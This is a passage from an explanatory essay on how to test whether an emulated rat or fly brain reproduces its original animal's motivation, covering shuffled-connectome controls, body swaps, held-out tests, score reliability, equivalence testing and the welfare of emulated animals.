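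Slow pressing therefore does not prove a physical fault, as the objection says, but the evidence does not show that motivation and ability are the same thing. A tester can first make the copy's motor neurons fire in the pattern of a fast press. If the paw still moves slowly, the fault is in the simulated body or the brain-body interface. If the paw moves quickly, the fault is in the brain model, and the tester can make rewards more frequent to see whether the copy speeds up as much as its original did. A normal increase from a slow starting point would suggest a problem in the motor circuits, while a weak response to reward would suggest a problem with motivation. A copy without working dopamine might well have both problems, and the tester would then have to restore its dopamine before trying to separate them.

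## Running the tests on an emulation and comparing it with the original animal

If an emulated rat stops pressing at the same breakpoint as its original, this may not show that the emulation reproduced the original's motivation. The simulated body may have produced the match, the developers may have tuned the emulation until it matched, or many rats in the colony may have the same breakpoint. Nobody appears to have ruled out all three explanations for any emulation, but researchers have worked out parts of the method on fly connectomes and living animals.

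### Control brains behind the same interface

A tester needs to know what a different brain would score in the same set-up. *The digital sphinx* describes a fly body run by a worm's connectome. One reviewer asked how the model's makers could have recognised that it was useless if they had not known from the start that the brain was the wrong one. A tester can check directly by replacing the emulated brain with another species' connectome, or even a random number generator, while keeping the body, interface and cage the same. If the emulation and the generator both stop at 95 presses, the breakpoint comes from the body or the stopping rule.

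Shuffled connectomes make better controls because they keep some properties of the real one, usually each neuron's number of connections. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) explains how to interpret the comparison for a fly larva's brain. If the shuffled networks share a property with the real one, the number and strength of connections explain it; if not, the exact placement of synapses matters. The study also used 1,000 stricter shuffles that swapped connections only within the same pair of cell classes. In an emulated rat brain, such a shuffle would keep the general route from dopamine neurons to the nucleus accumbens and change only which individual neurons connect.

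A control that is too weak makes the model look better than it is. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, found that the apparent advantage of a network wired like a fly's disappeared when it was compared with shuffled versions that preserved each neuron's number of connections. This held for all five shuffles, each trained three times.

A shuffle can also give the control brain an ability that the real brain lacks. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, evolved simulated foragers for 600 generations, some with a compressed fly connectome and some with shuffled versions. Two standard shuffles sent about 10.6% of the smell neurons' output straight to the neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real wiring. The shuffled foragers were fitter by the end,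 but not when Park averaged fitness over the whole run. Adding such direct connections to the real connectome raised its fitness in all ten repeats, while rewiring the same kinds of connection without creating these shortcuts made almost no difference.

If shuffling an emulated rat brain connects the sugar sensors directly to the leg motor neurons, the emulation might seem strongly motivated to get sugar. The tester should therefore keep the connections from sensory neurons and to motor neurons unchanged, and shuffle only the connections in between. When Park did this, the real and shuffled foragers ended up about equally fit.

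Control brains also need the same tuning as the copy. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) used wiring from four flies to train models of the circuit that tracks a fly's heading. A trained model held a heading to within about 1.6 degrees on its own wiring. Changing all the connection strengths by 1% raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. When they moved a model's trained settings to another fly's wiring, the error was typically 82 to 92 degrees, compared with 90 for guessing.

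A good fly connectome can fail completely when it is run with interface settings tuned for a different one. If a laboratory tunes its interface to the real connectome and then substitutes a shuffled one, the shuffled one will probably fail, but that failure won't be evidence about the wiring. A fairer procedure is to tune the interface for each brain by the same amount, using behaviour outside the motivation tests, such as walking and grooming, and then freeze the settings.

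### The same brain in different bodies

Swapping the bodies of two copies helps show whether a difference between them lies in their brains or their bodies. Suppose rat A's copy has a breakpoint of 60 and rat B's has a breakpoint of 20, each in a body modelled on its own rat. The tester puts A's brain in B's body and B's brain in A's. If A's brain still has a breakpoint near 60 and B's near 20, the difference lies in the brains. If A's brain now has a breakpoint near 20 and B's near 60, it lies in the bodies. Both brains will be clumsy at first because each learned to move in a different body, so they need time to practise before the test. A model without plasticity can't improve with practice, so a failure after the swap is hard to interpret.

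Smaller changes to one body show how far errors in the body model could distort a score. The tester might slow the legs by 10%, make the lever slightly stiffer or blur the simulated eyes, and repeat the test after each change. If slowing the legs by 10% lowers the breakpoint by 12 presses, a 12-press gap between copy and original is no evidence of a change in motivation unless the developers know the leg speed to better than 10%. This kind of check is easy to run in software but can't be done on a living rat.

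### Tests that nobody used to build the model

Suppose developers adjust the strength of the copy's dopamine signals until its breakpoint reaches 95, the same as the original's. The match shows only that the adjustment worked. It would have worked on many wrong models, because adjusting one number is usually enough to reproduce one score. The copy's breakpoint after a meal could still be good evidence, provided nobody used it in the adjustment.

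Developers can fit a model to a test without intending to. If they run the sucrose test, see the copy fail, repair something and run the test again, they are slowly fitting the model to that test. It is probably safest for a separate group to withhold some tests, along with the original animal's scores on them, until the developers have frozen the model.

This is stricter than the best-known proposal for judging artificial animals. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. The test differs by species, so an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. The test is meant to push AI towards the perception and movement skills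 that animals share, and large collections of recorded behaviour would serve as the benchmark.

That is a sensible standard for sensorimotor fidelity, but it leaves two gaps for motivation. A program trained on the recordings could pass by imitating them, and the first reviewer of *The digital sphinx* suspected that imitating a stretch of recorded behaviour may not be very complex. The standard is also based on the behaviour of a species, so an emulation of a generic rat would pass as easily as a copy of a particular one.

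Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, would also compare internal activity. A model passes their test if its internal activity differs from an animal's by no more than one animal's differs from another's. This would detect a system that produces the right behaviour by the wrong means. However, experimenters can record only a sample of the neurons in a rat's reward circuits.

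Testers can also change the conditions. Cipresso (2026), in *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations*, argues that a good fit to existing data cannot validate a model of someone's behaviour, and that the model should respond as the person would to disturbances that are new to it. The framework is for people, but it also suits a rat pressing a lever. Developers could build the copy using sessions in which the rat was hungry and the lever was easy to press. The tester would then feed the copy, deprive it of salt or make the lever harder to press. Zanichelli and colleagues also call for standard evaluations that include embodied behaviour and responses to controlled disturbances, which the field still lacks.

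### Simulated hunger, dopamine blockade and slow muscles

The four interventions in the table are useful because their effects on living rodents differ from test to test. In an emulation, the tester would raise hunger by stimulating the neurons that normally detect it, block dopamine by weakening its effect at the receptors, slow the muscles without changing the brain, and silence the taste neurons that respond to sweetness. In a model without receptors, silencing the dopamine neurons would be only a rough substitute for blocking dopamine.

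The tester can use one test to decide how strong each intervention should be. For example, the tester can weaken the copy's dopamine receptors until its breakpoint falls by as much as haloperidol lowers it in rats from the same colony. The matching breakpoint is then not evidence that the copy is accurate, because the tester chose the setting to produce it. The tester keeps that setting for the other tests and checks whether their results also match those of rats given haloperidol.

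Cells marked "inferred" are predictions based on how the test works or on a related experiment. The other cells summarise results from living rats or mice. The dopamine column includes animals that had lost all their dopamine.

| Test | More hunger | Dopamine blocked or missing | Slower movement | No sweet taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive ratio for sugar | Higher breakpoint | Lower breakpoint | Slow pressing from the start; lower breakpoint if time runs short (inferred) | Lower breakpoint (inferred) |
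| Lever with free chow | More pressing and more chow | Less pressing; as much chow or more | Less pressing, perhaps more chow (inferred) | Less pressing if sweetness made the pellets attractive (inferred) |
| Sucrose preference | More drinking, similar percentage (inferred) | Clear preference remains | Less drinking, same percentage (inferred) | Preference develops from the calories |
| Taste reactions | More liking | No change | Slower reactions to sugar and quinine alike (inferred) | No liking for sugar, normal disgust at quinine (inferred) |
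| Place preference for food | Stronger preference (inferred) | Learned preference may not show (inferred from morphine) | Fewer crossings, similar share of time (inferred) | Sugar's calories can still produce a preference |
| Sign-tracking | More cup visits, same approach to the lever (inferred from satiety) | Sign-trackers fail to learn; goal-trackers learn | More extreme index, if the second visit comes too late to count (inferred) | Little change with pellets that are not sweet (inferred) |

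The hunger entry for sign-tracking comes from *The Origins of Individual Differences in How Learning Is Expressed in Rats* (Patitucci, Nelson and colleagues, 2016), in which rats ate their fill of sucrose and were then shown a lever that had signalled it. Satiety affected their visits to the food cup but not their approach to the lever. This seems to conflict with the salt experiment, in which a new bodily need made rats rush to a lever they had always avoided. Perhaps a strong need for salt changes a cue's pull in a way that a full stomach does not. A faithful copy should show both results, but a model that multiplied the pull of every cue by the current bodily need would produce only the salt result.

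Matching the pattern is stronger evidence than matching one score because a model with a simple fault can easily get one score right. In a model where dopamine only made the animal more active, blocking dopamine would lower the breakpoint, as it does in rats. But the model would also eat less of the free chow and react more weakly to sugar in the mouth, and real rats do neither. To get the whole dopamine column right, the model needs a signal that affects work and attraction to cues but not the reaction to taste.

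The cells that show no change are as useful as the others, because interventions on a crude model tend to change everything at once. Each effect should match in size as well as direction. A program could reproduce the table simply by storing it, so the most convincing tests would combine interventions, such as hunger with a low dose of a dopamine blocker, or use doses that nobody had tried in living rats when the developers froze the model. Experimenters would then have to run the same tests on living rats.

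*A Touchscreen Motivation Assessment Evaluated in Huntington's Disease Patients* fits a falling curve to each mouse's response rate during a progressive-ratio session, with one number for the starting rate and another for how quickly it declines. The tester could use the same method to distinguish slow pressing from giving up early.

### How steady an animal's scores are

The table describes typical rats. Showing that a copy has kept one particular rat's motivation is harder, because the rat's own scores vary from one measurement to the next. Test-retest reliability describes this variation as the correlation between two measurements of the same animals on the same test. A reliability of 1 means that every animal keeps its place relative to the others, and 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second.

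Breakpoints seem fairly steady from session to session, though the clearest numbers come from monkeys. *Improving preclinical to clinical translation of cognitive function for aging-related disorders* lists the average and spread of breakpoints for each of 18 marmosets over three consecutive sessions. One animal averaged about 1 response and another 118. Leaving out one animal whose listed spread is too large to be possible for its average, the published figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.75 between two single sessions. The marmosets were between 10 months and more than 10 years old, so they probably differed from each other more than laboratory rats of a single age would. Sessions months apart may also agree less well than sessions on consecutive days.

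Sucrose preference is much less steady. Sundarakrishnan and Clarke (2022), in *Stable long-term individual differences in 50-kHz vocalization rate and call subtype prevalence*, gave 24 rats 12 one-hour tests over 24 days. They averaged the tests in pairs to cancel any preference for one side of the cage, which left six scores per rat. The six scores together had a reliability (Cronbach's alpha) of 0.61. The standard formula for shortening a test gives a reliability of only about 0.2 for a single pair. The equivalent figure for how often the rats made ultrasonic calls was 0.91 over the same weeks, so the rats themselves had not become erratic.

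The sucrose test may be even less reliable for individual mice. *Update in the methodology of the chronic stress paradigm* states that it can typically separate groups of mice but not individuals. For rats, *Chronic mild stress paradigm as a rat model of depression* cites advice to drop those with very low, very high or very variable sucrose intake before an experiment, typically around 20% of them. A laboratory choosing a rat to scan could reasonably avoid the very variable ones too. It would do better to keep rats with consistently very low or very high intake, since an average rat is the hardest to tell from the others.

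A rat's tendency to approach the lever or the cup is stable over the short term for a given reward, but it doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Patitucci and colleagues trained 32 rats with two levers, one signalling food pellets and the other sucrose. They classified each rat as a sign-tracker or goal-tracker separately for each lever, using a simpler score than the approach index. The published statistics imply that 26 rats kept their label on the left lever from one two-day block to the next, and 28 did on the right. But in the final block only 16 of the 32 had the same label on both levers, the number expected by chance. Rats that licked sucrose in longer clusters, a sign of liking it more, were also more inclined to goal-track for it.

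The emulation and the original animal must work for the same reward, and a match with pellets does not predict a match with sucrose. Researchers should also wait to scan the animal until its training is well advanced. In the large sample that Meyer and colleagues analysed, scores leaned towards goal-tracking on the first day, probably because the rats had already learned to collect pellets from the cup. The difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers was clear only by days four and five.

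Flies that are nearly identical genetically also differ from one another. Buchanan, Kain and de Bivort reported in 2015 that individual flies from the same inbred line have a lasting bias towards left or right turns in a maze. In 2020 Linneweber and colleagues studied another lasting difference, how directly a fly walks towards an object it can see, and traced it to how asymmetrically certain visual neurons are wired on the two sides of the brain. A connectome might therefore capture some of a fly's individuality, but both traits concern steering and are little guide to how strongly a fly is motivated to get sugar.

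### Whose copy is it?

An invented example shows what reliability means for a copy. Suppose the breakpoints of the rats in a colony have a standard deviation of 20 presses, and the test has a reliability of 0.7. The variance is 20², or 400. Lasting differences between rats account for 70% of it, or 280, and day-to-day noise accounts for the other 120. The typical gap between two scores, expressed as a standard deviation, is then:

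- one rat tested twice: √(120 + 120) = 15.5 presses
- one rat tested once, against the average of many runs of a perfect copy: √120 = 11 presses
- two different rats, each tested once: √(400 + 400) = 28 presses

Averaging many runs removes the noise from the copy's score but not from the original's single score, so even a perfect copy will typically miss that score by about 11 presses. If scores follow a bell curve, there is about a 76% chance that a perfect copy's average will be closer to its original's score than the average of a perfect copy of another, randomly chosen rat. For a test as reliable as one pair of sucrose sessions, the chance is about 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

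Using several tests makes the comparison much more accurate, which is the statistical case for comparing motivational profiles. With four unrelated tests, each with a reliability of 0.7, the right copy would be nearer to the original animal about 95% of the time. Related tests add less. For example, a breakpoint and the point at which a rat resets the lever are correlated, so together they count for less than two unrelated tests.

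Averaging runs also removes less noise than it does in the example. Part of a rat's day-to-day variation comes from how it slept or what it ate, and all runs from the same saved state start with the rat in the condition it was in when it died. To average out this variation, the copy would have to live through several simulated days between tests.

The way a scan is processed can make it hard to tell which individual an emulation was copied from. Yad and Nabila compared nine versions of the same small circuit, one from each of four flies and five made by reprocessing the data from three of those flies. In one fly, using different software to detect synapses changed the measured wiring by 78–83% of the difference between the two most similar flies. With other measures of distance, the figure ranged from 56% to 115%. The software comparison comes from a single fly, and they studied a compass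 circuit, so reward circuits may behave differently.

A laboratory that wants to claim it has copied an individual should build the copy at least twice from the same images, using different software. If the two copies differ in motivation as much as two animals do, the claim fails, even if one of them matches the original well. Carboncopies Foundation similarly reserves the word "upload" for copies that carry an individual's memories or the strengths of its synapses, and considers any other copy a generic model.

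### Equivalence testing and a baseline nobody can extend

A statistical test may find no reliable difference between a copy and its original because the copy is accurate, or because the data are too noisy to reveal an error. The criterion that Feather and colleagues propose has this weakness, because a model passes if a test fails to distinguish the model-to-animal distances from the animal-to-animal distances. They add that the model-to-animal distances should not be systematically larger, but they set no limit on how large a difference is acceptable, so a poor model could pass if few animals are tested.

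In an equivalence test, the tester presumes that the copy differs meaningfully from the original until the data show otherwise. The tester chooses in advance the largest difference that would not matter, say 10 presses either way, and the copy passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin. Noisy data widen the interval and make it harder to pass.

In the example colony, with many runs of the copy, the interval extends about 18 presses either side of the measured difference if the original rat had only one session. Even a perfect copy then has no chance of passing. With more sessions it does:

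| Baseline sessions for the original | Interval around the measured difference | Chance that a perfect copy passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±18 presses | 0% |
| 5 | ±8 presses | 31% |
| 9 | ±6 presses | 73% |
| 12 | ±5 presses | 87% |
| 16 | ±4.5 presses | 96% |

Passing one test is only modest evidence that an emulation matches the original rat in particular, because about a third of all pairs of rats in this colony have long-run breakpoints within 10 presses of each other.

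Park's foragers show how much the result can depend on the margin. Park allowed a difference of 0.10 fitness units. The interval for the difference ran from −0.026 to 0.045 against one kind of interior shuffle and from −0.096 to 0.002 against the other. The connectome passed both comparisons, but it would have failed the second with a margin of 0.075. Park chose the margin after the first experiment but before calculating these intervals. An emulation laboratory should choose its margin before testing either the copy or the original, and should make it clearly smaller than the usual difference between two animals.

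A destructive scan kills the animal, so if the emulation later behaves oddly on a test the original never took, the laboratory cannot check whether the original would have done the same. It must therefore choose the tests, the number of sessions and their order before the scan, and plan for the drugs and diets it will need.

More sessions also change the animal. Rats improve with practice, and the copy inherits the effects of that practice, so its first session is in effect the one after the original's last. In *Assessing reward preference using operant behavior in male and female mice*, mice had five daily progressive-ratio sessions, and the experimenters treated the first three as habituation and analysed only the last two. A baseline of 12 sessions might similarly need three or more habituation sessions beforehand. Experimenters could also keep testing living littermates with the same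 training alongside the copy, to estimate how much an ordinary rat's scores would have drifted by then.

An original that exists only in software survives being copied. Carboncopies Foundation's *The Brain Emulation Challenge* generates artificial neural tissue, simulates microscope images of it, and asks teams to reconstruct the circuit from the images. Because the makers know exactly how the circuit works, they can compare the reconstruction with it as often as they like. A laboratory could rehearse the whole procedure this way with an artificial creature that seeks simulated food. It would learn how often its methods pass a bad copy or fail a good one before it used them on a rat. The rehearsal could not show whether real brains depend on something the artificial ones leave out.

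### The welfare of the emulated animal

Many of these tests are unpleasant. Experimenters keep rats at 80–90% of their normal weight, make them sick with lithium chloride to teach them an aversion, and shock flies on their way to food. An accurate copy might be worse off than the original in one respect, because the tester can put it through these tests thousands of times.

Nobody can yet say whether an emulated animal would feel anything. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposes that researchers assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the animal it copies, and treat it accordingly. He reasons that ignoring an emulation that suffers is cruel, which is a worse mistake than wasting some effort on software that feels nothing. On this principle, a laboratory that would need approval to starve a rat for a day should follow the same rules when it starves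 the emulation.

An obvious objection is that this protects far too much, since the present fly models have no hunger signal and stimulating their taste neurons is hardly the same as feeding an animal. Caution could reasonably increase as the models become more complete. But motivation tests complicate this approach, because each test a copy passes is a further reason to think it resembles the animal in the ways that matter for welfare. A copy that responds to hunger, works to end it and avoids a shock as the original did has the strongest claim to protection, but testers will also most want to run that copy again.

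Sandberg also points out that software allows pain to be blocked without side effects, which is not possible in a living animal. This would suit a test of sugar preference but ruin a test of how much shock a fly will accept for food, since the fly's dislike of the shock is part of the measurement. For such tests, the tester can still work out beforehand how many runs the comparison needs and stop there. In the example colony, 25 runs of the copy already reduce its own noise to about 2 presses, so another thousand would add almost nothing. The tester can also replace hunger or shock with a reward, a heavier lever or a longer wait wherever one of these would answer the question as well.
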